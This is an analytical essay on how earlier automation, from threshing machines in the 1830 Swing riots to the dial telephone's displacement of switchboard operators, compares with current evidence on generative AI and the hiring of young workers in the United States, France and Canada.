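Contagion explains how riots spread but not why labourers were ready to join in. Aidt and Leon-Ablan (2021), in *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest*, tried to separate contagion from economic conditions, which they measured by such things as cereal farming, enclosure and the number of families in agriculture. They conclude that economic conditions set off the riots, and that the spread from parish to parish more than tripled the direct effect of those conditions. People who could lead a riot mattered only because they helped it spread. An earlier draft,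 *Structural factors or contagion?* (Aidt and Leon, 2018), also found that the type of farming and the capacity to organise were significant.

If riots spread like this, comparing parishes with and without machines will miss part of the machines' effect. A crowd that gathered to break a machine in one village might burn ricks the next week in a village that had never had one. The second village would then count as evidence that riots happened without machines. Caprettini and Voth allow for distance from Elham, where the riots began, but not for riots in neighbouring parishes. On the other hand, most machines had stood in barns for years before anyone rioted over them, and some might never have led to a riot without news of riots elsewhere.

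### Whether the riots held back the machines

Hobsbawm wrote in 1952 that the labourers of 1830 were perhaps the most successful of all machine breakers, because threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". In their draft of September 2019, Caprettini and Voth tried to confirm this by searching newspapers from eight years between 1832 and 1853 for mentions of threshing and mowing machines. Parishes at an average distance from a place where rioters had attacked machines adopted 42 per cent more of them than parishes where an attack had happened. They also had a third more patenting inventors in the ten years or so after the riots. Caprettini and Voth concluded that the riots had slowed technology and invention for decades.

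A version dated ten weeks later omits the claim, as does the article published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2020. In their abstract, Caprettini and Voth replaced the sentence about slower adoption with one about enclosure.

The result is uncertain, partly because it relied on the same kind of advertisements, which mention only a small share of machines. Rioters also attacked machines where farmers already had many of them, and a farmer who bought one in 1825 and kept it had no reason to buy another in 1835. Caprettini and Voth adjusted for earlier adoption, but only of the machines they had found. The patent result is even harder to interpret, because rural parishes had very few inventors and it is not obvious why a riot over threshing would have discouraged them.

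Hobsbawm may still be right, since some farmers surely decided that a machine was not worth the risk of arson. But nobody has a reliable count of threshing machines before and after the riots. One small clue is that in the unemployment survey, a few years after the riots, parishes with a machine on record before 1830 still had more men out of work in winter than other parishes. Either many of the machines were running again, or the labourers had not found other work to replace threshing.

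## Whether the dial telephone left operators without work

American census records let researchers trace telephone operators to their later jobs, which they cannot do for the farm workers who threshed grain by hand. Feigenbaum and Gross find that the dial telephone eliminated most of the switchboard jobs open to young women, but that young women who reached working age afterward were as likely to be employed as those before them. Women already working as operators did worse, especially those over 25.

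### How a call went through

Every telephone in a manual exchange had a wire running to a switchboard. When a customer made a call, a light came on in front of an "A" operator, who asked for the number. On some boards she could connect the call herself. More often she passed it to a "B" operator, who rang the other telephone and completed the circuit. A call to another part of the city might need a third operator in between. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, report that at busy times an A operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000. The A operator also timed calls and wrote the tickets for customers' bills.

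Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the first automatic telephone switch in 1889, supposedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and was redirecting his calls. In the later version with a rotary dial, each turn of the dial sent pulses of current that moved selectors at the exchange until they reached the right line. The switch took over only the connection of local calls. Operators still handled long-distance calls, emergencies and enquiries, and they served anyone whose telephone had no dial.

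### Why the conversion took so long

Strowger offered his system to the Bell companies, which did not reply, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Bell managers thought operators gave better and more flexible service, and they disliked making customers do part of the work. AT&T began testing automatic equipment in 1902 but found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. Independent companies were the first to use automatic equipment, especially in rural places where it was hard to staff a switchboard all night.

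AT&T changed its mind because its network grew. N subscribers can be connected in N × (N − 1) / 2 ways, which is about 50 million for an exchange with 10,000 subscribers and more than a billion for a city with 45,000. As a city grew, each call went through more operators and each operator had to learn more exchange names, so the company's need for operators grew faster than its number of customers. In 1930 one writer at AT&T warned that if growth continued, the company would within a few years need most of the young women in American cities.

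In 1917 AT&T's engineers advised its regional companies to convert the large cities to dial service, where they expected to need 70 to 80 per cent fewer operators. The first Bell dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919.

The slow pace after that had two causes. The first was that operators' work was connected to nearly everything else a telephone company did. Callers used to ask for an exchange by name and then give a four-digit number, but they could not enter a name on a dial that had only numbers. Engineers solved this by printing letters beside the numbers, so callers could dial a three-character code for the exchange. The companies also had to replace telephones and directories, find another way to time calls for billing, teach the public to dial, and persuade regulators to approve new charges.

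Feigenbaum and Gross describe this problem with a simple model. Each activity in the company, such as billing, involves a task of its own and also depends on how calls are switched. Machines can do either task, and the activity costs less if both tasks use the same method:

cost = 1 − (α / 2) × (number of the two tasks done by machine) − β (only if both use the same method)

Here α is the saving from using machines for both tasks, and β is the saving from having the two match. The table shows the cost for invented values of α = 0.2 and β = 0.15.

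| Method | Cost of the activity |
|---|---|
| Both tasks by hand | 0.85 |
| Switching by machine, the other task by hand | 0.90 |
| Both tasks by machine | 0.65 |

Installing the switches alone would raise the company's costs whenever β is more than half of α. The company gains only if it also changes its bills, telephones and directories, and it has to pay for those changes too.

The second cause was the size of the exchanges. Automatic switches saved a great deal in a large city and very little in a village, so the companies converted small exchanges only as the equipment improved or the town grew. Population had nearly ten times the explanatory power of any other factor considered in accounting for which cities had converted by 1940. Local managers also had some freedom over timing. Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, waited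 until March 1939.

Dial telephones made up 32 per cent of the Bell system in 1930 and 60 per cent in 1940. The Depression slowed new installations, and wartime limits on the use of copper almost stopped them. The last exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, converted to dial at midnight on 4 June 1978.

### The senators' complaint

The best-known protest against the dial telephone was a resolution from Carter Glass of Virginia, which the US Senate passed without objection on 22 May 1930. It ordered the telephone company to put manual telephones back in the Senate's rooms within 30 days. The text, reprinted in Government Executive's *Technophobia 1.0* (2010), does not mention jobs. It gives three reasons for the change: dial telephones were harder to use than manual ones, had not made the service faster, and required senators "to perform the duties of telephone operators".

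Henry Ashurst of Arizona praised Glass for his restraint, saying the Congressional Record would be unfit to mail if it printed what senators really thought of the dial. Clarence Dill of Washington asked why the resolution did not cover the whole city. Glass said he hoped the company would take the hint.

The day before the deadline, Millard Tydings of Maryland proposed letting each senator choose, because some of the younger ones liked the dial. The dial's opponents blocked him. The company then offered telephones that could be used with or without the dial, and the Senate accepted them. Dill still complained that dialling took two hands and good light, and that a caller who did not turn the dial quite far enough got a wrong number.

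The senators' main point was that dial telephones gave work to customers, which had worried Bell's own managers decades earlier. Shiller nevertheless uses the vote as evidence of fear about jobs. Government Executive, a magazine for federal officials, calls the episode technophobia. That fits Dill's complaints a little better, but Glass did not mind other people dialling as long as he did not have to. TIME's *The Senate Week* (1930) gave the resolution one line in a list of the week's business.

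### Who feared for the operators' jobs

Other people did worry about the operators. Local newspapers often reported the job losses when an exchange converted, and one 1932 headline blamed the dial for leaving nearly 70,000 people jobless. In February 1932 the government's *Monthly Labor Review* published an article on the dial and unemployment, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics reprinted in 1936. AT&T's staff also wrote an internal memo on how the dial affected employment. It is dated 31 May 1930, nine days after the Senate vote, though the timing may be a coincidence.

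Operators had little independent voice while the first large cities were converting to dial. Company unions had replaced their own unions in the early 1920s. By the end of the 1930s, representatives of operators' unions were arguing with AT&T executives at congressional hearings. A 1940 statement from the hearings warned that telephone service would be "thoroughly and completely mechanized" within a few years, but this took until 1978.

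"Panic" describes the wider fear of technological unemployment after 1928 better than it describes the reaction to the dial telephone. Concern about operators' jobs lasted for most of two decades, rose locally whenever an exchange converted to dial, and led to articles, reports and hearings. This does not look like a sudden wave, although nobody has measured how many newspaper reports were alarmed and how many only told readers when to start dialling. The people who warned about job losses were mostly different from the senators who refused to dial.

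### How many operators there were

The number of telephone operators kept rising for a decade after the Bell system adopted the dial. The table gives census totals in thousands, including operators of private switchboards in offices, hotels and hospitals.

| | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators in the telephone industry | 73.0 | 134.6 | 182.0 | 152.7 |
| Operators in other industries | 2.4 | 5.7 | 22.8 | 41.2 |
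| Telephone-industry operators who were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 | 72% | 69% | 59% | 28% |
| Telephone-industry operators who were married | 8% | 12% | 23% | 40% |

In the 1930s the number of operators at telephone companies fell by about 29,000, or 16 per cent, while other employers added 18,000. The combined number fell by about 5 per cent during the worst decade for employment in American history, so the total alone understates the loss at the telephone companies.

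The change by age was much larger. Operating a switchboard had been a first job for young women, but by 1940 most operators were older. Multiplying the shares by the totals gives about 108,000 young operators in 1930 and 42,000 in 1940, a loss of some 65,000 jobs. Over the same ten years, the number of other operators, most of them older women, rose from about 74,000 to 110,000. The companies still needed people for long-distance calls and enquiries, and preferred experienced staff for this more complicated work.

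The totals also allow a rough check on the 70,000 jobless in the headline. Suppose that 32 per cent of all telephones were on dial in 1930, and that a converted exchange needed half as many operators as before. The country's 182,000 operators would then be 84 per cent of the roughly 217,000 needed without the dial, so the dial would have replaced about 35,000 jobs. If a converted exchange needed 80 per cent fewer operators, the dial would have replaced about 63,000.

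Conversion continued after 1930, so 70,000 is a high but possible estimate of the jobs the dial had made unnecessary by 1932. It is much less believable as a count of people left jobless. Many of those jobs had never existed; the companies would have created them only if they had kept the old equipment while the network grew. Others had belonged to women who left to marry or take another job, and the companies did not replace them.

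*Telephone Operators*, an article on the engineering history site ETHW, puts the peak number of AT&T operators at more than 350,000, in the late 1940s. That would be more than twice the 1940 census total for the whole industry. The two sources may count people differently, but some growth is plausible because wartime shortages had halted conversion to dial while people went on using the telephone.

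### What happened when a city converted

National totals mix the effect of the dial with those of the Depression and the growth of the network, so comparing cities that converted to dial with cities that did not gives better evidence. Feigenbaum and Gross focused on 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people in 1920, because these usually converted all at once. By the 1940 census, 261 of them had converted.

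The simplest version of the method takes two invented towns where 4 per cent of young working women were operators in 1920. One converts in 1925, and by 1930 the share there is 1.5 per cent. The other keeps its switchboards, and its share is 3.5 per cent. The fall in the second town cannot be due to the dial, so the effect of the dial is the difference between the two changes:

(1.5 − 4) − (3.5 − 4) = −2 percentage points

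This comparison depends on the assumption that the two towns would otherwise have changed in the same way. An event study tests the assumption by lining cities up by the number of years before or after their own cutover, so Lawrence in 1924 and Lowell in 1939 are both at year zero. If the cities that converted were already changing differently, a gap would appear before year zero. Feigenbaum and Gross also adjusted for population, since larger cities converted earlier and differed in other ways, such as how many girls stayed in school.

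Before a city switched to dial, its number of young operators was growing somewhat faster than in other cities, which fits the account of a company struggling to find enough of them. Afterwards the number immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent and did not recover. The lost jobs made up nearly 2 per cent of all those held by young, white, American-born women in the city. Feigenbaum and Gross studied this group because it supplied most of the operators, and AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940.

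The census took place only every ten years, so a city that converted to dial in 1928 appears in the data two years after its cutover and then twelve years after. The two-year steps in the event study therefore compare different sets of cities. Operators' jobs fell so sharply in all of them that this matters little for that finding, but it would make a brief rise in unemployment hard to see.

Feigenbaum and Gross separately analyzed the telephone companies' whole staff and found that the number of operators of all ages fell by nearly half after a cutover to dial. The companies hired more clerks and mechanics. The technicians who maintained the new equipment were mostly men.

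### The women at the switchboards

Falls of this size did not always mean mass dismissals. Preparing an exchange for the dial took two or three years, and turnover among operators was as high as 40 per cent a year. At that rate, a company that stopped hiring permanent staff when preparations began would have 36 per cent of its operators left after two years and 22 per cent after three. Departures alone could therefore reduce the staff by about as much as the dial did, while temporary operators kept the exchange running until the changeover. In practice fewer would have left, because 40 per cent was the highest rate and the women who had stayed longest were probably the least likely to go.

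The Women's Bureau of the Department of Labor surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities. According to Feigenbaum and Gross's summary of its 1933 report, the Bureau found that 18 were working for the telephone company again a year later, some of them in other cities. Another 33 had jobs elsewhere, with ten in shops, eight in offices, seven at private switchboards and four in factories, while the others included waitresses, nurses and beauticians. The remaining 27, more than a third, were not working. Many of the women with jobs had been unemployed for a time and now earned less. The telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find places for the displaced operators, whom the Bureau considered "a large enough group to be of public interest".

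The survey covered only 78 women in two cities, too few to represent the whole country, and had no comparison group. Some of the 27 might have stopped work within the year anyway. The Depression may also explain some of the unemployment and the lower pay.

To deal with both problems, Feigenbaum and Gross compared each operator they had traced through family trees with working women of about the same age, background and family situation who lived in the same neighbourhood of about a thousand people. They found such neighbours for about three-quarters of the operators. They then tested whether operators fared worse relative to these neighbours in cities that converted during the next ten years than in cities that did not. The table shows the effect of a cutover on operators ten years later, in percentage points.

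| Age at the first census | Still an operator in the telephone industry | Working at all | In a lower-paid occupation than before, among those working |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | −8.1 | −3.6 | +10.1 |
| 16–20 | −5.0 | −2.8 | +6.2 |
| 21–25 | −8.3 | −3.2 | +18.6 |
| 26 and over | −12.0 | −7.5 | +6.1 |

Most operators left the switchboard within ten years, with or without a cutover to dial. Without one, only about a quarter were still operators at the next census. A cutover lowered that share by 8 percentage points, removing about a third of those who would have stayed. The fall looks small beside the 50 to 80 per cent drop in young operators because the share was already low.

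Women over 25 lost the most because they were the most likely to have made a career of the job. Without the dial, around 40 in every 100 would still have been operators ten years later. The dial put 12 of them out of that job and left 7 or 8 without paid work. For younger women, the estimated effect on working at all is smaller and could be due to chance.

The results for lower-paid work are less certain when split by age. A simpler comparison, without the individual matching, gives 12.5 points for women aged 21 to 25 and 9 for those over 25, so the wide gap in the table may not be real. The average effect of about 10 points is more certain. In cities without the dial, operators who still had jobs were in occupations that paid about 8 per cent more than their neighbours'. In cities that had converted, the advantage was about 2 per cent. These figures use the typical pay of women in each occupation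 in 1940, so they don't capture pay cuts for women who kept the same kind of job.

The most obvious new job for a displaced operator was at a private switchboard, and according to ETHW many found such work. *Automation and the Plight of Young Workers*, an early draft of the research, reported that displaced operators were more likely to take these jobs. In the published results, the dial raised the chance by less than half a percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. The seven women in the Women's Bureau survey may have held such jobs only briefly. About one displaced operator in eight moved to another job in the telephone industry.

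Many women who left the switchboard married or became mothers, but those under 26 did so about as often in cities without the dial. The dial therefore did not simply send young operators off to marry, contrary to what newspapers sometimes suggested. It may have made unmarried operators over 25 a little more likely to marry. Operators in converted cities, mainly the older ones, were also somewhat more likely to move away, which suggests that some were willing to move far to find another job.

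The family trees could make the harm look smaller than it was. Users of the genealogy site usually enter their own ancestors, so women without children are probably less likely to appear. This makes it easy to miss single women who stayed at the switchboard for twenty years, and they had the most to lose. The reweighting could correct for this only with facts from the first census, and that census could not show who among the younger women would later have children.

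### The young women who came later

A girl who was 12 when her city converted to dial was too young to be an operator, but the change could still take away her chance of becoming one. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that, because turnover was so high, the dial may have closed off a first job to 10 or 15 per cent of the women in the generations most likely to have become operators.

After a cutover to dial, the share of all young women (working or not) who were telephone-company operators fell by 0.66 percentage points. The share who were working at all was effectively unchanged, rising by 0.03 points. The shares who were married or at school also hardly changed, so on this evidence girls did not stay on at school because there were no jobs at the exchange.

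If none of the would-be operators had found other work, the share working should have fallen by 0.66 points. Feigenbaum and Gross can rule out a fall of that size only at just above the 10 per cent significance level, while economists usually ask for 5 per cent. Other jobs therefore probably made up for the loss, but the estimate is too imprecise to be certain. Several checks support the result. Conversion had no clear effect on employment in larger cities or among women aged 26 to 35, and the result held when Feigenbaum and Gross allowed for the growth expected from each city's mix of industries. Too few young women left the converted cities to have hidden a loss of jobs.

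The next table shows how the jobs of young working women changed after a cutover, in percentage points.

| Occupation | Ages 16–25 | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operator in the telephone industry | −1.51 | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Restaurant worker | +0.81 | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.52 | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Beauty parlour worker | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
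| Sales clerk | +0.08 | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| Office machine operator | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| Other office clerk | −0.26 | −0.21 | −0.31 |

Restaurant and secretarial work account for most of the job growth that offset the loss of operator jobs. Secretaries earned about as much as operators, but waitresses earned less. Women in their early twenties divided fairly evenly between restaurant and secretarial work, and their occupations paid about as well on average as before. Girls under 21 went mostly into restaurants, and the average pay of their occupations fell by almost 2 per cent. Because fewer than two in a hundred of these girls had lost a place at the switchboard, a fall of that size suggests a heavy loss for those who would have been operators, although the estimate is imprecise.

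The claim that entrants were unharmed is therefore true of their chances of having a job and only partly true of the jobs themselves.

### Where the other jobs came from

Telephone charges usually went up after a cutover, so cheaper goods, the optimists' usual explanation, cannot account for much here. The companies used the cost of the new equipment to justify higher rates to their regulators. Dialling also did little to make other businesses more efficient. Feigenbaum and Gross calculate that it saved less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone.

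They also checked whether the would-be operators had pushed other people out of restaurant and office jobs. Young, white, American-born women did not make up a larger share of these workers after a city switched to dial, so the occupations must have grown to take them in. Judging by the numbers of electricians, mechanics and truck drivers, cities did not happen to get electricity or motor vehicles at the same time as the dial.

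Employers might instead have hired the extra women because wages had fallen. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign of this, but wages are the weakest part of the evidence. The census first asked about them in 1940, so there are no earlier figures. Feigenbaum and Gross had to compare cities that converted just before and just after the year the wages refer to, and young women with older women and with men. Their results cannot exclude a rise or fall of 10 per cent. A fall of 8 or 9 per cent would be a serious loss to the women and could help explain why employers hired more of them.

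Feigenbaum and Gross favour the explanation that employers found new uses for young women once the telephone company stopped hiring so many, a process known in the task model as reinstatement. As an example, they suggest a doctor who had wanted someone to take notes but could not compete with the telephone exchange for staff. Note-taking and the job of stenographer already existed, but employing a stenographer in a doctor's surgery was new.

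In cities that converted to dial, most of the additional typists and secretaries worked in industries that had not employed such workers in the same city up to 1900. Secretarial work was spreading across industries everywhere in these years. The five industries that used it most employed 63 per cent of secretaries in 1910 and 46 per cent in 1940. But it spread further in cities where the exchange had converted than in other cities.

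This is good evidence for secretaries and fits the theory well. It does not cover restaurants, which took in more of the young women than offices did and showed no similar growth in new industries. The census categories may be too broad to show such growth, for example in drug stores, which were starting to serve food and employ waitresses. Restaurants may also have found it easier to hire once the telephone exchange stopped hiring, at the same wage or a slightly lower one, but no one has enough wage data to tell.

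### Where it went worse

Young women's employment did fall after a cutover to dial in cities where the first years of the Depression were most severe, and it fell more where the local slump was worse. It also fell in cities that depended heavily on manufacturing. Factories mostly employed men, so they had less reason to create office jobs for women.

The newspapers that worried about operators in 1932 may have been right about their own towns, even though the average city recovered, because shops and law firms were unlikely to create jobs for typists while losing customers. Critics of the dial and economists who blamed the slump were each partly right, since it took both the dial and the slump to leave these young women without work.

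The small size of the change also helped. In a typical city the dial removed about two of every hundred jobs that young women held, and offices and restaurants, which were already growing, could take in an extra one or two workers in every hundred without much difficulty. Had the dial removed twenty jobs in every hundred, they would have needed to grow by half or more at once to employ everyone, and these cities' records cannot show whether they would have.

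## What the three episodes can show about AI and jobs

The young women who would have become operators found other work in the cities partly because there were so few of them. People who use the past to argue about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether today's workers would find other jobs so easily. In a 2025 survey on digital technology, 62 per cent of French people thought that AI puts jobs at risk, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury (DG Trésor). The survey asked about jobs in general, so someone could agree while feeling safe in their own. In Shiller's theory, such fear could lead to job losses if it made people put off spending, but an opinion poll cannot show whether anyone did.

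Economists at DG Trésor, the French Treasury, write that new jobs made up for those lost in earlier technological revolutions, although they also want public training programmes to help people change occupation. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) likewise write that employment continued and real wages rose after earlier waves of invention because people can do so many kinds of work, but they add that each wave was different.

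Others use the same history as a warning. In their 2024 paper on Ricardo and Thompson, Acemoglu and Johnson argue that AI may raise average productivity while replacing many workers and making the remaining jobs worse. In 2026 the Stone Center drew lessons about technology from the fall in handloom weavers' pay. Merchant, whose book defends the Luddites, concludes that workers should have a say in how employers use machines. That conclusion does not depend on a prediction about employment, since a call-centre worker could want a say over AI without expecting to lose the job.

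### Two inferences from the past

The hopeful inference, written out in full, goes like this:

1. People feared that earlier machines would leave large numbers permanently out of work.
2. Total employment grew in the long run.
3. Therefore total employment will also grow in the long run after AI.

The history supports the first two statements well. The conclusion follows only if whatever brought work back before, whether cheaper goods, new tasks or rising demand, also operates with AI. The three episodes are also less independent than they seem, because the Luddites, the Swing rioters and the telephone operators lived through stages of one long industrialisation, in two countries that both grew rich from it. And the conclusion covers only the total number of jobs, so a worker can't use it to predict the next fifteen years in one trade.

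The fearful inference has the same form:

1. Machines took over the work of hand spinners, weavers and long-serving telephone operators, and many of these people or their successors were worse off for years.
2. AI is taking over work that people do now.
3. Therefore many of these people will be worse off for years.

For workers to end up like the weavers, AI would have to replace them, not just help them. A bookkeeper who checks twice as many accounts with AI is not in the weaver's position if clients want twice as many accounts checked. Displaced workers would also have to lack equally good jobs to move to and have as little protection as the weavers, who had no unemployment insurance and for much of the period could not legally form unions. The history is mixed, since most younger telephone operators found other work or left the labour force much as they would have without the dial.

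Both conclusions could be true, because one is about the total number of jobs and the other is about particular workers. Deciding which applies to AI requires evidence about AI, and some now exists.

### Young workers in the United States

Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They divide occupations into five groups by how easily a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could automate their tasks. The task ratings come from GPT-4, itself a language model.

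Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. The gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and employment in the whole sample rose by 6 per cent.

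The gap comes from hiring. Workers left or lost their jobs less often than before at every level of exposure, and among young workers the drop was no smaller in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed.

How people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes data on whether people hand tasks over to the model or work on them with it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but did not fall consistently where they mostly work with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, which is most of what a beginner knows, and worse at what they learn from experience. They tested this by rating occupations on both kinds of knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on book learning, but the link was no longer significant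 once the researchers controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation.

### France and Canada

French hiring shows a similar pattern. In *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues find that permanent hires of young people have fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. Contract terminations have also fallen, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ clearly from that at other firms. The trade magazine Le Monde Informatique puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

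The Canadian evidence points the other way. *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (CityNews Toronto, 2026) reports on a Statistics Canada study from late October that compares the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. The hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4.0 to 3.3 per cent, a drop of about 18 per cent, in jobs with little exposure to AI. It fell less, from 3.2 to 3.0 per cent, or about 6 per cent, in jobs where AI could substitute for people and should matter most.

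The hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs did fall sharply, from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, points out that the rate was above 5 per cent around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic. The Bank of Canada also sees little sign of a large effect, though it finds hints that some people have more trouble getting work in the most exposed occupations.

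Canada's experience shows that weak hiring alone is a poor sign that AI is affecting jobs. *The Weakest Link*, a study of the country's youth labour market, attributes more than 89 per cent of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring and the rest to people losing or leaving jobs. People starting their careers depend on hiring more than anyone else, so a general hiring freeze hurts them first, whatever its cause.

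### Whether AI caused the American gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. They report several findings that count against their headline figure.

The most damaging one concerns education. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell 18 percentage points more in the most exposed of the five groups than in the least exposed. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this gap to 9 points. In another sample of firms, the gap shrinks from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 could be due to chance. Something other than AI, such as lost schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. But if AI replaces the knowledge that people acquire at college, allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect, so the true figure could lie anywhere between the adjusted and unadjusted ones.

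The gap was also changing before ChatGPT. Exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic, and by mid-2020 they had gained 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs. They have since lost 30 points. The first 13 reversed the boom, which was over by about the time ChatGPT appeared. The other 17 are harder to explain as a return to normal, because the decline continued for more than three years after exposed jobs had returned to their old position.

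Remote work is another possible cause. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research suggesting that working from home makes employers less keen to hire young people, perhaps because beginners are harder to train remotely. AI can often do the jobs that people can do at home, so the two causes are hard to separate. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI and junior hiring weakened considerably once they controlled for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that controlling for it reduced their gap only from 18 points to 15, and that the gap also appeared in jobs people cannot do from home. The two teams used different data, and nobody has settled which is right.

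The payroll sample may also exaggerate the gap. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap grew by 13.2 points in the ADP records but by only 2.2 points in a large government survey of households, an increase small enough to be chance. The two sources match closely for finance, information and professional services, but in schools, hospitals and public administration the survey shows exposed jobs doing better. ADP's clients in the sample are also larger than the average American firm, so some of the young people they did not hire may be working for small businesses that the records don't cover.

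Other evidence supports AI as a cause. The decline is steepest in the states where people use Claude most, and it continued after interest rates, another possible cause, had stopped rising. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. AI probably caused some of the gap in American office work, but the evidence does not show how much.

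### The gap beside the dial telephone

For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP sample in November 2022, there were about 98 in June 2026. The number with jobs in the two most exposed groups fell from about 57 to 51, while the number with other jobs rose from about 43 to 47. The gap of 19 per cent therefore does not mean that 19 per cent of young people are out of work.

Suppose instead that six of the 57 had moved to less exposed jobs and nothing else had changed. The numbers would be 51 and 49, with everybody still working. But the number of exposed jobs would have fallen by 11 per cent while the number of others rose by 14 per cent, so the same method would give a gap of 21 per cent. The gap measures shifts in young people's employment between occupations as well as job losses.

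Feigenbaum and Gross found a much larger shift when exchanges converted to dial, and then checked whether young women were working at all. The ADP records can't be used to check this, because they cover only people employed at the sampled firms. The table compares the two sets of results.

| | Dial telephone | Generative AI, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of comparison | Cities with and without the dial | More and less exposed occupations |
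| Period | Ten years, for women already in the job | November 2022 to June 2026 |
| Young people in the affected jobs | Down 50–80% | Down about 11% |
| Older workers in the affected jobs | Women over 25 were 7.5 points less likely to be working ten years later | No comparable gap |
| Young people in work of any kind | No clear change | Down 1.9% at the firms studied, with no comparison group |

The dial telephone mainly hurt older operators already in the job, while American figures suggest that AI is hurting new entrants. One reason is that switching an exchange to dial ended most local operating work at once, including for women who had done it for years. AI seems so far to have reduced hiring of beginners in occupations that still employ experienced people.

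The contrast may be less sharp than it looks. The number of older operators rose nationally during the 1930s, even though individual women over 25 lost their jobs when their exchanges converted. Counts by age alone would have suggested that the dial spared older workers. The AI figures by age also count different people at different dates, so they could miss similar losses, although the fall in departures is some evidence that few existing workers have been pushed out. *AI and employment* (Gibson, 2026) cites a recent report that found vacancies in the most threatened occupations falling for people with several years' experience too. Fewer vacancies would hurt experienced workers only when they needed a new job.

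The census was also taken only once a decade, so it could miss a delay of a year or two in finding a first job. The ADP figures cover less than four years, so they would show such a delay but could not yet show whether it had ended.

### How AI differs from the earlier machines

The dial telephone removed about two of every hundred jobs that young women held in a typical city. In the ADP sample, exposed occupations lost about six jobs for every hundred young workers, and growth in other occupations made up for about four. Some of those six would have been lost even without AI. Exposed occupations employed 57 of every hundred young workers, but that figure is a poor guide to how many are at risk, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank occupations against one another, so some always count as exposed. Hand spinning is closer to the most alarming views of AI, since it employed about 8 per cent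 of the British population before machines took over almost all of it.

Generative AI has spread faster as a tool than the power loom or the dial telephone did, but the figures do not show how fast it has taken over work. Power looms wove 1 per cent of British cotton cloth in 1812 and 55 per cent twenty years later. The Bell system took about twenty years to put 60 per cent of its telephones on dial. Two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI by early 2026, a little over three years after ChatGPT appeared. Genre and Parpais, who surveyed about 7,000 firms for the Banque de France, found that the firms used it mainly in support functions such as administration. A firm counts as a user even if AI does very little of its work, whereas a dial telephone could bypass the operators on every call to another dial exchange in the city.

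How fast employers cut staff affects who bears the loss. Telephone companies could shrink largely by not replacing the many women who left each year. Employers who use AI seem to be doing much the same. To cut staff faster than people leave, they would have to dismiss current workers. DG Trésor reports that the first redundancies attributed to AI are concentrated in finance and computing, but also that some firms use AI as an excuse for cuts they wanted to make anyway.

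**Range of tasks.** Neither a threshing machine nor a dial switch could do the other jobs a displaced worker might look for. Many would-be operators became typists and secretaries, but the Stanford study now counts office clerks, bookkeepers and receptionists among the occupations more exposed to AI. A young person who cannot get a first job in programming may find that offices are also hiring fewer beginners. The least exposed occupations include manual work, cleaning and health care, which a graduate may be unwilling or unqualified to do. The closest parallel is the families who lost their income from hand spinning and came to depend on weaving, which machines took over a generation later.

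**New tasks.** When the telephone companies hired fewer young women, offices that had never employed a secretary began to do so. Feigenbaum and Gross could detect this because the census recorded each person's industry as well as her occupation. A similar change would be hard to see in the AI studies so far. The Stanford team sorts jobs by an official list of occupations from 2010, so a job invented since then would appear under an old heading, and they acknowledge that their measures of AI use cover mostly existing tasks. Researchers could repeat the telephone test for AI by checking whether young people are entering occupations new to their industry, and whether this happens more where employers use AI heavily.

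New tasks also have to meet a stricter condition than they did in 1930, because they will restore jobs only where people do them better or more cheaply than AI. The dial switch could not take dictation, so it could not replace a stenographer. AI that can draft letters might also do part of whatever new office work appears.

Cheaper goods brought work back to the cotton mills because sales grew faster than output per worker. The opposite seems to be happening in programming. Adjerad and Vermersch (2026), at France's national statistics office, report that in both France and the United States, programming employment has turned down over the past two years while the value the industry produces is rising. Most of the decline appears to have fallen on young people entering the field.

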